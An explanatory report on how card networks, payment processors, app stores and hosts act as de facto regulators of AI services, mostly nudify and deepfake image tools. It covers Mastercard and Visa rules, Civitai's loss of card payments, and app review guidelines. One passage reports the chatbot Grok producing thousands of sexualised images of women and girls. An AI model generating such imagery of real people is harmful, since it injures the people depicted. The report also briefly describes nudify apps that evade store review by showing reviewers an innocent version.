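# Payment processors, app stores and hosting providers as de facto regulators of AI services

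## What these intermediaries are and why AI services depend on them

Payment processors, app stores and hosting providers act as de facto regulators of AI services when their terms of business determine whether a service can charge its customers, appear on a phone or stay online. They have this power because AI services depend on them, not because a legislature granted it. An AI service rarely owns everything it needs to run, and the companies that supply the rest can stop doing so. An intermediary here means a company that provides an AI product with payment, distribution, hosting or another necessity, in a role other than developer. Google can be both an intermediary and a developer, since it runs an app store that carries other firms' AI apps and also develops the Gemini models.

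Even a small consumer image generator can depend on several of these companies. A subscriber pays a monthly fee, types a description on a website or in a phone app, and gets back a picture. The firm downloaded its model rather than training one, and it rents computers to run it. Its contracts may entitle it to some notice, but a supplier that decides to stop serving it can usually do so with little technical delay.

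| Supplier | What it provides | What it can switch off | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card network (Visa, Mastercard) | Links banks and sets the rules for card payments | Card acceptance at every bank in the network | Usually days or weeks, because the decision passes through the acquirer |
| Acquirer | The bank that accepts card payments for the merchant and answers to the network for the merchant's conduct | The merchant's card account | Days, or at once for a serious breach |
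| Payment processor (Stripe) | Runs the checkout and passes the networks' and acquirers' rules on to the merchant | The checkout, and sometimes payouts of money already collected | The same day |
| App store (Apple, Google) | Lists the app, reviews updates, often collects payments | New downloads, updates and in-app purchases; installed copies usually keep working | The same day |
| Cloud host (Amazon) | Servers, storage and the chips that run the model | The service itself, and its data if the firm kept no copy | Minutes |
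| Content delivery network (Cloudflare) | Stands between the site and its visitors to speed up and protect traffic | That protection; the site's own server keeps running, slower and open to attack | Minutes |
| Sign-in provider (Google) | Lets users log in with an account they already have | That way in | Minutes |
| Model repository (Hugging Face, Civitai) | Lets people publish and download models | Further downloads, but not copies already on other machines | Minutes |

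The harm from a refusal depends mostly on how easily the service can find a replacement. A website can often change its content delivery network in an afternoon. But a merchant that moves to a new acquirer must still follow the same Visa and Mastercard rules, and in most countries an iPhone app that Apple rejects has no alternative store. The type of harm also varies. Civitai, a large repository of image models, stayed online after losing its card payments in 2025, whereas losing a host can shut a site down permanently. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes the end of MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes (fake images and videos of real people) with more than 650,000 users. When it shut down on 6 May 2025, its operators said that an unnamed "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that they had lost too much data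 to continue.

### Why most of the cases concern sexual deepfakes

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. In cases involving AI, a model generates the image. A nudify service is a website, app or bot that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude within minutes and requires no technical skill. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) identified nearly 200 such programs, which draw on face-swapping software that programmers have shared freely since 2017.

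Ding and Suresh also explain why attention moves from the developers of these tools to the companies they depend on. The usual safeguards for image models include blocking certain words in a user's request and testing the model with hostile requests before release. Both depend on a developer who wants to prevent abuse and a product that takes typed requests. A nudify service takes only a photo, and its purpose is abuse. Labels also do little, because a fake nude can humiliate its subject even when every viewer knows it is fake. If the operator will not cooperate, the remaining option is to go through its suppliers. Ding and Suresh name several: GitHub, which hosts the code; Google, which lists the tools in its search results; and Visa and Mastercard, through which the sellers get paid.

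An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone can download and run on their own computer. Stable Diffusion and Flux, two widely used image models, are open-weight. A LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) is a small add-on file that adapts such a model to produce a particular person, style or subject. Much of a model consists of large grids of numbers. Training a LoRA leaves each grid W unchanged and produces two thin grids, B and A, whose product the software adds to W, giving W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, thin grids eight numbers wide hold about 65,500 in total, or 0.4 percent as many. A hobbyist can train a LoRA at home from a modest set of photos and post it on a repository. Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 "deepfake" variants of open-weight models on Hugging Face and Civitai, most of them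 sexual.

A repository can control who downloads a model, but not what they do with it afterwards. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) describes the same difficulty with file-sharing. Regulators had relied on companies that carried, hosted or indexed other people's material, but the newest peer-to-peer programs no longer had a central website that could be held responsible and shut down. Zittrain expected the pressure to shift to the software's developers. A person who runs an open-weight model at home needs no card payment, app store or host, so most of the suppliers in the table provide no service that they could withhold from that person.

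Commercial nudify services depend far more on these intermediaries. In July 2025 the online publication Indicator inspected the source code of 85 of them. Its article *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reports that Amazon and Cloudflare supplied hosting or content delivery to 62, and that Google's sign-in worked on 53. Some took card payments through PayPal, Coinbase, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through a go-between named Luxury Fintech. If Amazon and Cloudflare refused service, the effect would probably be smaller than the figure of 62 suggests, because that figure combines hosting with content delivery, and a site that loses only content delivery still has its server.

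Sites that publish the finished images rely on many of the same firms. Hany Farid, Sophie Nightingale and Sarah Morgan gathered 400 web addresses over six weeks in early 2026, narrowed them to 88 sites hosting AI-generated NCII, and identified the providers serving each one. Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Protonmail dominated, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Among Infrastructure Providers Serving Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026). Google responded that it could not investigate without the specific domains.

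The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, also found highly concentrated infrastructure behind nudify sites. Its *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) traces many of the sites to a smaller number of connected operators who share hosting and branding. One supplier's refusal could therefore affect many sites at once, but an operator with several brands in several jurisdictions can lose one and keep running the others.

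These services have a large audience. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* reports almost 21 million combined visits to 31 sites in May 2025, though the smallest had only 375. Nudify sites also advertise what they do, charge for it, and leave traces in their page code that a journalist can read. App stores and card companies policed pornography long before generative AI, so they already had rules to apply. These factors help explain why most of the documented cases involve sexual deepfakes. They probably also make these cases relatively easy to detect, so the lessons may not apply to harms that nobody advertises.

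### Where the intermediaries sit

Ding and colleagues drew on more than a hundred sources, among them academic papers, news investigations, laws and companies' terms of service, to map the technologies behind AI-generated NCII. They arrived at 11 categories, which they group by five roles:

- Creation: training datasets, generative models, and the interfaces (websites, apps, chatbots) through which people use the models.
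- Distribution: the channels that carry the images, from social media to dedicated deepfake sites.
- Proliferation and discovery: deepfake creation communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores.
- Supporting infrastructure: developer platforms, such as GitHub, Hugging Face and Civitai, and "critical service providers", which include cloud, domain-name and sign-in companies.
- Monetisation: payment processors, including card and cryptocurrency services.

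Nearly all the suppliers of the image generator above fall under discovery, infrastructure or monetisation. Separating models from interfaces is useful because an intermediary usually controls one interface and not the model behind it. In January 2026, after the chatbot Grok had produced thousands of sexualised images of women and girls, the social network X restricted the chatbot on its platform to paying subscribers. Journalists found that free users could still reach the same model through Grok's own website and phone app. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its store, but that could have affected only the app.

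The map puts card networks, acquirers and processors in one category, so it is too coarse to show which of them made a decision. The categories also overlap, since an app store can be part of the payment system. ISD found that most of the Telegram bots that make NCII accept Telegram Stars, a virtual currency that users can buy through Apple's or Google's store, and that this route bypasses the usual payment checks.

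### Private rules and Kraakman's test

In private regulation, a body outside the state makes and enforces rules for other people's conduct. One example is a trade association's code of practice, which a firm can often escape by leaving the association. De facto regulation is private regulation that binds a service in practice because the service cannot easily operate without the company that sets the rules. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, places such companies within what the legal scholar Julia Black calls "decentred regulation", in which regulation moves from the state to many other locations.

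Gatekeeper liability is different again, because here the law does intervene. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term for liability that falls on private parties who could disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. He was thinking mainly of lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain reproduces the four criteria by which Kraakman judged whether the law should compel such a refusal:

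1. There is "serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter".
2. Private incentives to keep the gate are "missing or inadequate".
3. The gatekeepers "can and will prevent misconduct reliably", whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeepers to detect the misconduct "at reasonable cost".

Serious misconduct and weak private incentives are the reasons for imposing a duty. Reliability and cost determine whether the duty would work, and they are equally useful for judging an intermediary that acts without one. In practice, this means asking whether the company can detect the misconduct, whether it is willing to act, whether the wrongdoer can easily go elsewhere, and whether the cost is tolerable. Kraakman's measure of cost also included the burden on innocent third parties, such as the friction that policing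 creates between a gatekeeper and its honest customers.

Nudify apps can be hard to detect, even though many nudify sites are blatant. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes at length from an investigation by Matt Burgess of WIRED, which uncovered a network of more than 400 connected domains and apps. Many of them posed as language tutors or workout coaches. After each download, the app contacted a server that determined whether the user saw the innocent version or the explicit one. Arriving from an advertisement on Meta's platforms was apparently one trigger for the explicit version, so a reviewer who had not come from such an ad could well have seen nothing wrong.

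How much an intermediary can detect depends partly on its relationship with the customer. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn away people they judge bad on some simple criterion, from chaperones, who know a client well enough to monitor and influence what the client does. He added whistleblowers, who alert the authorities. A sign-in provider is at most a bouncer. An app store that reviews every update is somewhat like a chaperone, though it sees far less of an app's business than an accountant sees of a client's.

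Laidlaw objects that the traditional theory covers only the misconduct of the people gatekeepers screen and leaves out their rights, including freedom of expression and privacy. The objection is persuasive even though Kraakman counted harm to innocent people. In his calculation, a large enough benefit elsewhere could outweigh the harm to an artist whose lawful account a processor closes by mistake. A right to an explanation or an appeal would be harder to override.

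### Policy, pressure and legal duty

An intermediary may refuse service because of its own policy, public pressure or a legal duty. Apple's policy, for example, has long prohibited pornographic apps, including nudify apps, as the company pointed out in November 2026 when it published stronger guidelines. Tsai, who writes a software blog, found it telling that Apple responded to apps that already broke its rules by strengthening the rules. Public pressure contributed earlier in 2026, when Apple and Google removed dozens of nudify apps after the press covered a count by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group.

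Legal duties are scarcer. The federal Take It Down Act, in effect since May 2026, gives platforms that carry users' posts 48 hours to remove intimate images after a report. Ding and colleagues also read 63 state laws on sexual deepfakes and found that most punish individuals. Only five explicitly address technology companies, and the researchers coded those five as concerning either the platforms that distribute images or the tools that create them. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 leaves American online services with wide discretion because, as Laidlaw describes it, it shields them both when they fail to act on unlawful content and when they restrict access to it. Before that statute, screening users' posts could increase a company's liability. Zittrain recalls that in 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy to a publisher's stricter standard for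 defamation because Prodigy screened what its users posted.

It is often hard to tell which of the three was decisive. A company that drops a customer a week after a critical news story will usually cite its terms of service, and those terms may well have prohibited the customer's business all along.

Public bodies can also influence intermediaries without passing a law, which political scientists call orchestration. In *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2021, first published in 2009) argued that states and international organisations should orchestrate the voluntary standards that businesses and campaign groups were already writing, and that they were doing too little of it. In their account, orchestration could be "directive", relying on state authority, or "facilitative", relying on support. In *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*,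 Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015) define orchestration more narrowly, as enlisting a willing third party in a shared goal by offering it material help or endorsement, without the power to compel it. They contrast this with delegation, where a principal grants authority through something like a contract and can take it back.

The narrow definition fits the AI cases badly. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay and called on them to refuse sellers of deepfake NCII tools and content. The attorneys general asked for cooperation, but bringing lawsuits is part of their job. A definition that fits such cases has to include the threat of legal action as well as persuasion and support.

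The narrower theory still helps explain governments' motives. Abbott and colleagues expect governments to favour orchestration when others could veto a formal mandate and when officials want some distance from the outcome. In their account, orchestration's main weakness is that an orchestrator has to choose partners who share its goals, and those partners often cannot do the job. Payment and cloud companies are more likely to be able to do the job but unwilling. They lose revenue with each paying customer they drop, and an attorney general who wants them to cut off a nudify site has no contract with them to enforce.

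## How card networks and payment processors set rules for AI platforms

Unlike an attorney general, a card network has a contract it can enforce, although that contract is not with the merchant. Mastercard licenses banks, and "customer" in its rulebooks means a bank. When a subscriber buys $10 of credits on an image site, the payment processor collects the card details and passes them to the acquirer, which is the site's bank. The acquirer sends the transaction over the network to the bank that issued the card, and the money comes back along the same route. Each company on the route has agreed to follow the rules of the company above it. A network that wants a website to stop selling something therefore puts pressure on the acquirer, and the acquirer or its processor deals with the website.

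### What a bad merchant costs its bank

Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) summarises for acquirers the network's broadest rules on content, numbers 3.7 and 5.12.7 of its main rulebook. A bank must not engage in or facilitate anything illegal, or facilitate anything that, in Mastercard's opinion, "damages or may damage the goodwill or reputation of the Corporation". Only Mastercard decides what might hurt its reputation, whereas a court could decide whether a sale was illegal. The reputation rule applies whether or not any other standard mentions the conduct, so it covered nudify services without a specific rule about them. Mastercard also announces new categories of concern on an online portal for its banks, and a merchant may first hear of them from its processor.

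Mastercard enforces both rules through its Business Risk Assessment and Mitigation programme, known as BRAM. A case runs as follows:

1. Someone refers a merchant to Mastercard. The police, a copyright holder, an industry group, a cardholder or another "stakeholder" can do this, and Mastercard's own staff also look for cases.
2. Mastercard checks that the merchant takes its cards and that the merchant or its bank has broken a standard. If so, it notifies the acquirer.
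3. The acquirer has five business days to reply, or two if a government body started the case or Mastercard chooses the shorter limit. It has to send the merchant's application and contract, monthly sales for each web address, and a plan for putting things right.
4. Mastercard decides whether a violation occurred and sets the penalty.

The merchant has no formal part in this. The twelve kinds of information that Mastercard requires from the bank do not include a response from the merchant to the accusation.

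Mastercard may charge a bank $200,000 for each merchant whose illegal or brand-damaging sales the bank has put through the network. If the bank has clear and convincing evidence that the violation began less than 80 days before the notice, Mastercard may instead charge $2,500 a day from the first day of the violation, so a ten-day-old violation would cost $25,000. Because the charge applies per merchant, an operator who ran five nudify brands through five accounts at one bank could expose that bank to $1 million in charges.

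Mastercard's grounds for reducing the charge include prompt action, which generally requires the bank to stop the offending activity within two business days of the notice. The bank ordinarily has five business days to answer the questions, and Mastercard may allow more time once the bank confirms that the activity has stopped. A bank that wants the reduction will therefore tend to stop the sales before it knows whether they broke a rule. It could make the merchant take down certain pages, but closing the account is quicker and more certain to stop the sales.

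Other banks can also see that a merchant's account was closed. Mastercard runs a shared list of terminated merchants called MATCH Pro (Mastercard Alert to Control High-risk Merchants). In a BRAM case, an acquirer that uses the list and has dropped the merchant must show that it added the merchant to the list, and must produce the search it ran before signing the merchant. Another bank may still accept a listed merchant, but it would have a warning on file and would have to hand it over if Mastercard opened a second case.

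Visa works through acquirers too, under the Visa Integrity Risk Program. According to Visa's public policy statement, *Combatting illegal activity*, acquirers that serve adult merchants must register with Visa and regularly confirm that those merchants comply. Visa can fine an acquirer that supervises them badly, or suspend it from the program. Visa reports that acquirers' corrections and terminations of non-compliant merchants rose fivefold between 2020 and 2024. It gives no underlying numbers and does not separate pornography from gambling or any other business, so the figure is evidence of heavier enforcement in general but provides very little evidence about AI.

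### From Pornhub to consent records

The present rules for adult sites grew out of a dispute in December 2020, when Mastercard stopped processing payments for Pornhub over unlawful videos on the site. The trade publication Payment Expert (2025) describes both this episode and the 2022 restrictions on the advertising arm of Pornhub's owner, MindGeek, which were imposed during a lawsuit against Visa over the company. Mastercard's withdrawal still serves as a precedent. A group of attorneys general, including those of Kentucky and Massachusetts, cited it in a footnote to their 2025 letter to the payment companies (Coleman and Campbell, 2025).

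Pornhub carried videos uploaded by its users, and Mastercard next addressed uploads in general. On 14 April 2021, it announced new requirements for every seller of adult content in *Protecting our network, protecting you* (Verdeschi, 2021). The seller's bank would have to certify that the seller had effective controls to monitor, block and take down illegal material, and the seller would have to document the age, identity and consent of the people depicted. Verdeschi, a Mastercard senior vice president, wrote that the company was acting then because anyone with a smartphone and a Wi-Fi connection could now publish.

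Corepay's *Mastercard Adult Content Revisions*, a payment processor's guide for its merchants, describes the standards Mastercard introduced for adult sites in October 2021. A site has to review each upload before publication and monitor live streams in real time. It has to send its acquirer a monthly report on complaints, keep search terms that suggest abuse out of its marketing, and give Mastercard a temporary account on request to view content behind the paywall. Visa later issued rules for user uploads that Segpay, a processor with many adult merchants, described as very similar, so a site could not avoid such requirements by accepting only Visa. Visa requires merchants to resolve complaints within five business days and to remove illegal content immediately.

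These standards shifted attention from particular videos to a site's procedures. After 2021 a site with no unlawful pictures could still break the rules if it lacked the paperwork. Critics objected mainly to the effect on lawful workers. In a complaint against Mastercard's policy, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2023) argued that processors were dictating how and when adult performers got paid. It cited surveys in which more than half of the sex workers who responded reported a bad experience with a financial institution, and one in which a sixth had lost a credit card or had an application refused. Because those surveys cover personal banking as well as sales, they show how financial firms treat sex workers in general but don't isolate the effect of the 2021 standards.

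### What the rules now require of AI-generated content

Consent records suit a business that films people, because a performer can show a passport and sign a form. A generated picture may resemble a real person who never posed for it, in which case the site would need consent from someone its users have probably never met. If the picture shows no real person, there is no one to ask for consent, but the site may find that hard to prove.

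Visa bans the use of its network to buy content that depicts non-consensual sexual behaviour or child sexual abuse, and says these rules "also apply to computer-generated content". It also requires adult merchants to keep records showing that every person depicted is of legal age and has consented. Visa's statement does not explain how an image generator should meet that requirement for invented people.

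Visa has been more specific about classification. It requires every merchant to have a four-digit category code that describes its line of business. Since late 2025, Visa has required code 5967 for adult content, including AI-generated adult content (Feebeck, 2026, *What You Need to Know about VIRP Updates*). Feebeck writes for LegitScript, a company that monitors merchants for banks and processors. Code 5967 began as a category for telephone sales and is still officially titled "Direct Marketing – Inbound Teleservices Merchant", but an update to Visa's *Merchant Data Standards Manual* added website subscriptions and video streaming to its scope. Merchants under this code are in Tier 1, the highest of Visa's risk tiers, which brings closer scrutiny and higher fees. Adult-content merchants that operate under a lower-risk code violate Visa's rules. An image generator whose users make mostly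 landscapes and some erotica does not fit well into any of these categories.

The fees look affordable for an AI site that can find a processor willing to sign it up. Segpay's *Visa's VIRP Puts Merchants in the Spotlight* reported a registration charge that had risen from $500 to $950, plus 0.1 percent and ten cents on each American transaction. The transaction fees come to 11 cents (1.1 percent) on a $10 monthly membership and 20 cents (0.2 percent) on a $100 annual plan.

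Mastercard also classes remote sales of adult content as a speciality that requires registration, alongside gambling, tobacco and pharmaceuticals. Its reputation rule, 5.12.7, covers AI content without naming it. After the attorneys general wrote to Mastercard in August 2025, the company told Payments Dive that it had "zero tolerance for unlawful activity", but the rule also extends to lawful sales. Payment Expert points out that the Take It Down Act is directed at content platforms, not card networks or digital wallets, so the networks' rules on AI imagery are largely their own.

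### Why the rules tighten on the way down

Visa says that its policy is to process any legal transaction, that it does not moderate what merchants sell, and that it cannot see which goods a transaction paid for. Merchants nonetheless face much stricter rules, and the incentives of the companies between them and Visa explain much of the difference.

If an image site sells $50,000 a month on Mastercard and its acquiring bank clears 1 percent, the bank earns $6,000 a year from the account. (The sales and the percentage are invented for illustration.) A single $200,000 fine would wipe out more than 33 years of that income, so the bank does better to close the account if it puts the yearly chance of a fine above 3 percent. Its contract may require the merchant to reimburse the fine, but that helps only if the merchant still has the money. The bank faces no BRAM penalty for dropping a merchant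 whose business was lawful.

A processor has more to lose than an acquirer because thousands of merchants may depend on its relationship with one or two banks, and a scandal at any one merchant puts the rest at risk. In the 2025 dispute over adult video games, processors rejected a proposed compromise, citing Mastercard's rule 5.12.7 and the risk to its brand, according to a report carried in TweakTown's *Mastercard's policies led to adult game censorship*. The processors were applying Mastercard's rule about its own reputation and had to guess what Mastercard would object to.

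Monitoring companies also guess. Mastercard may reduce a bank's penalty if the bank has hired an approved monitor, which must examine a merchant's entire site, including members-only areas, and report potential violations within five business days. If Mastercard finds something the monitor missed, the bank has to explain why. A monitor therefore risks more by missing a violation than by reporting a harmless site. *Deepfake; Real Risk* (Feebeck, 2025) describes the result at LegitScript, which had seen card networks send notifications about AI image generators with no apparent adult marketing. Because a generator's safeguards are hard to verify from outside, LegitScript began on its own initiative to report such merchants as an elevated risk, even where their terms prohibit explicit pictures. The article is partly an advertisement for LegitScript's services, so the company has a reason to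 exaggerate the danger, but the article is good evidence of the company's own reporting practice.

According to Feebeck's 2026 article, LegitScript also treats a merchant as non-compliant if it mainly offers fictional depictions of, for example, bestiality or non-consensual sex. The wording of Visa's ban on content "depicting nonconsensual sexual behavior" leaves it unclear whether the ban was meant to include a drawn or generated scene between people who do not exist, and a monitor has strong reason to choose the broader reading.

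Screening is also becoming more intensive for reasons unrelated to AI. New Mastercard requirements on scam merchants, meant to catch fraud, took full effect on 24 July 2026. According to Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?*, acquirers must now scan every new merchant's website before processing begins and investigate certain warning signs within 72 hours. An image-generation service that opens an account goes through the same scan, so the acquirer learns early what kind of pictures it makes.

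Specialist "high-risk" processors accept merchants that ordinary processors refuse, and charge them more. Pornographic film companies have used them for years, so an adult business can survive a mainstream processor's refusal. Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, spent most of 2025 testing whether it could do the same.

### Civitai, January 2025 to November 2026

Civitai hosts other people's models and also generates images on its own servers. Customers pay for memberships and for Buzz, an on-site currency they spend on generating images. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Civitai. The news site 404 Media has repeatedly shown people using it to make nonconsensual intimate imagery.

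Civitai (2025) told its users in October that payment processors had threatened in January to cut off its ability to take payments unless it removed all sexual content, and that better moderation would not have been enough. If this is accurate, the processors demanded much more than Visa does, since Visa accepts lawful adult content from merchants that register and keep records. Civitai is the only source for this threat, and it described it nine months later while explaining an unpopular change to its customers.

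Civitai tried to keep sexual content while giving up the parts most likely to worry a bank. It later wrote that it had added several categories to its moderation system in April to meet the processors' needs. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* lists the bans the site announced that spring, which covered incest, self-harm, bodily excretions, diapers, guns pointed at people, and "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis. Models of real people could stay, but they became harder to find and no longer earned their makers money. Some of these bans could follow from the card networks' published prohibitions, since hypnosis raises a question of consent and diapers can suggest children. Urine and vomit raise neither issue, so the concern there is more likely reputation. In its announcement, Civitai mentioned scrutiny from regulators, legislators and the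 general public, and said that "some things" had to change.

The concessions failed, and on 20 May Civitai told its users that its card processor would stop serving it on 23 May. Civitai later updated the notice, *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), to say that the processor had left a day early and without warning. The company promised cryptocurrency payments within the week and direct bank transfers for American users the week after, and it expected cards to return in June. It urged users to stock up on Buzz or buy a full year's membership while their cards still worked.

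Users asked why Civitai should keep the spring bans when they had not prevented it from losing its card account. Civitai answered that it had needed the bans even to open talks with specialist processors, and that dropping them would end those talks immediately. A platform can therefore keep following a payment company's conditions after that company has left, because the next one will start from the same conditions.

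On 22 May, the day the card payments stopped, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image based on a real person, whether a celebrity or a private individual, regardless of content rating. The notice described the removal, to be completed that week, as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Civitai also attributed the change in part to new AI regulations in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, and 404 Media's own reporting had added to the pressure. The payment talks explain the one-week deadline better than the regulations do, but the regulations may well have made the ban likely in any case.

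This ban is far wider than Visa's published rules, which concern sexual content, but there is a sound practical reason for that. A user can combine a LoRA that reproduces someone's face with an explicit model to produce pictures that the LoRA's maker never posted. A repository that checks only the sample images would let such a file through, whereas a ban on all likenesses removes the need to predict how anyone will use it. The ban also hurt people who had made harmless portraits, and it came too late to contain the files, since users archived more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

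Card payments did not return in June. Civitai relied on gift cards, cryptocurrency and a service called ZKP2P, and the number of people who bought Buzz fell 53 percent, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. The loss of card payments explains only part of the drop. Civitai had encouraged customers in May to stock up, so some may still have had Buzz left in September, and others presumably left because the models they came for were gone. The figures count buyers rather than money, and they come from a company with a grievance. Even so, nearly half as many people as before were still buying through channels that most shoppers would find inconvenient.

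In its May notice, Civitai explained the cut-off by saying that some payment companies label generative-AI platforms "high risk", especially those with mature content from users. By October it had approached every high-risk processor that would listen. It reported that even these had strict requirements, because the open sharing of AI models made them nervous. At that point, Civitai had not found a card processor among the specialists that serve filmed pornography.

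### One company, two sites and three currencies

Civitai split its service in two so that it could take card payments on a site without sexual content. In August 2025 it had launched Civitai Green, a filtered view of the main site. On 13 October it made Green a separate platform that took cards through Stripe, and it divided its currency, Buzz, between the two sites. Customers could buy Green Buzz by card and spend it only on Green. Yellow Buzz worked only on the main site and was the only type that could now pay for sexual images. Blue Buzz, which users earn for free through activity on the site, worked on both sites but could now pay only for "safe for work" images.

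The restriction on Blue Buzz annoyed users who had never paid anything. Civitai called it essential for integrating card payments safely. A currency that worked on both sites would have made it harder to separate the business that Stripe served from the one it did not, though Civitai did not explain Stripe's reasoning. Civitai also argued that bad actors had been using free credits to test its safety filters. The restriction depended on the type of image and did not cover tools. Users could still train a LoRA with Blue Buzz, even if it would later be used to make explicit images, because Civitai classed training as infrastructure work.

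In October 2025 Civitai described civitai.com as its "freedom-first platform" and told users that this "hasn't changed and won't change". That had changed by November 2026. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's weekly updates, shows civitai.com blocking mature generations while a separate address, civitai.red, carries them. Prizes won on civitai.com are paid in green Buzz, while winners on civitai.red can choose green or yellow. A bug fix from October 2026 refers to card-paying members, so Civitai takes cards again. Civitai.com now follows the rules that Civitai wrote for its card-paying offshoot, and the content over which the company lost its processor has moved to civitai.red.

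How the mature site gets paid is less certain. Sogni (2026), a rival image service, says that the move to civitai.red happened in April 2026 and that the mature site accepts only cryptocurrency. But Sogni is competing for these customers, and the release notes confirm the split but not the means of payment.

Civitai.com and civitai.red still share one library. Since early November 2026, publishers have been able to give a model a separate title, description and cover image on each site. Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content, but the files, downloads and reviews are the same on both. A customer of the card-paying site can therefore download a file that civitai.red advertises for quite different purposes. Stripe may know this and accept it because the sale it processes does not itself involve mature content. This is a modest result, given that the 
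original demand, according to Civitai, was to remove all sexual content.

### Who made the decision?

Civitai has not named the processor that left. Its May 2025 notice refers to "our current card processor", and 404 Media did not name the company in its report. In an older, undated notice, Civitai said the payment company Paddle was taking over its card payments, but Paddle may no longer have handled them by May 2025.

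The card networks' role is even harder to establish. The May and October announcements blame "payment companies" and "payment processors" and do not mention Visa or Mastercard. Any argument that a network gave a direct order has to rely on statements by Civitai's staff, who heard from the processor, at least one step removed from the network. A network could have opened a case and alerted the acquirer, the acquirer could have acted on its own, or the processor could have decided that the account was not worth the risk. Civitai's statements best fit the last explanation. It wrote that the processors had found the site "outside their comfort zone" and called the cut-off a "policy choice", which would be an odd way to describe a proven breach of network rules.

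Visa and Mastercard would still share responsibility even if no one at either network had heard of Civitai, because they wrote the reputation rule and set the $200,000 charge, and a processor can reach its decision from those without instructions. Whether the network singled out the merchant or the processor acted on its own matters more for the remedy. In the first case, the merchant needs the network to change its mind, whereas a merchant with a cautious processor might only need one willing to take more risk. Civitai searched for nine months and did not find a processor for its whole site.

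### Tensor.Art

After Civitai's bans in May 2025, many of its users and model makers moved to Tensor.Art, another site for generating images and sharing models. *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (404 Media, 2025) reported that about seven weeks later, in July, Tensor.Art announced it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic content and models of real celebrities because of pressure from payment processors. The article also noted that Tensor.Art disabled Civitai Import, which had let people easily transfer their Civitai models. Tensor.Art may have disabled it because an influx of models that Civitai had just banned for the sake of its own payment talks would have been hard to explain to a processor.

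Civitai and Tensor.Art restricted much the same content under pressure from payment processors, but in a different order. Civitai still allowed both sexual content and models of real people when its processor gave notice. It then stopped allowing models of real people so that it could continue talks with other processors. Tensor.Art restricted both at the same time. It described the restrictions as temporary and, like Civitai, blamed processors in general.

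Two cases within two months make it less likely that Civitai had simply encountered one unusually strict processor. They are consistent with a common cause further up the payment chain, as is LegitScript's report that October that card networks were increasing their scrutiny of AI image generators. But processors read the same news and hire the same monitors, so they could have adopted the same policy without instructions from a network. The timing also makes a specific rule about AI a less likely cause. Visa began to enforce its classification of AI-generated adult content only in late 2025, months after both sites had changed their policies, and it placed such content in an expensive category in which merchants may lawfully operate.

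## How app stores approve, pressure and remove AI apps

An app developer usually knows which company made a decision about its app, because Apple and Google each write and apply their own store's rules and have a contract with the developer. A merchant who loses card payments may never find out which company in the payment chain was responsible. Apple and Google can exert control by publishing guidelines, reviewing an app before release, attaching an age rating, accepting or rejecting updates, placing the app in search results and advertising, and removing it altogether.

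### What the guidelines prohibit

Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires apps that generate text, images or video to prevent users from producing prohibited material and to let them report offensive output without leaving the app. Google's examples of violations include non-consensual sexual deepfakes, malicious code, and AI apps "primarily intended to be sexually gratifying". The policy doesn't cover apps that only host AI content made elsewhere, or productivity apps that add AI to an existing feature, such as suggested email drafts.

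Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, in the version of April 2026, reached AI apps mostly through general rules:

- Sexual content: guideline 1.1.4 bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and makes no exception for generated images.
- Users' content: under guideline 1.2, an app has to filter objectionable material, respond to reports and let abusive users be blocked. Apple may remove an app without notice if people end up using it "primarily" for pornography or the objectification of real people.
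- Chatbots: guideline 4.7 makes the developer responsible for a chatbot's compliance with the other rules, and requires an age check for anything that exceeds the app's own rating.
- Personal data: guideline 5.1.2(i) requires a developer to disclose any sharing of personal data "with third-party AI" and to get explicit permission first.

The word "primarily", which both companies use, favours large general-purpose apps. A chatbot that makes some sexualised images but far more ordinary answers is not primarily a pornography app. Apple can still act against it under guideline 1.1, which extends to anything "in exceptionally poor taste, or just plain creepy". Apple explains where it draws the line by quoting a Supreme Court justice's remark about knowing it when he saw it. Like Mastercard's rule about its own reputation, guideline 1.1 lets the company act against products that no specific rule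 anticipated, but it gives developers little help in predicting when the company will do so.

### What a reviewer can check

According to Apple, experts review every app. The developer has to supply a working login, switch on the servers behind the app and explain any feature that isn't obvious. For a flashlight app, this shows the reviewer nearly everything the app does. An image generator is harder to inspect because its output depends on what each user uploads and types. The model also usually runs on a server, so the developer can replace it or loosen its filter after approval without submitting anything to the store.

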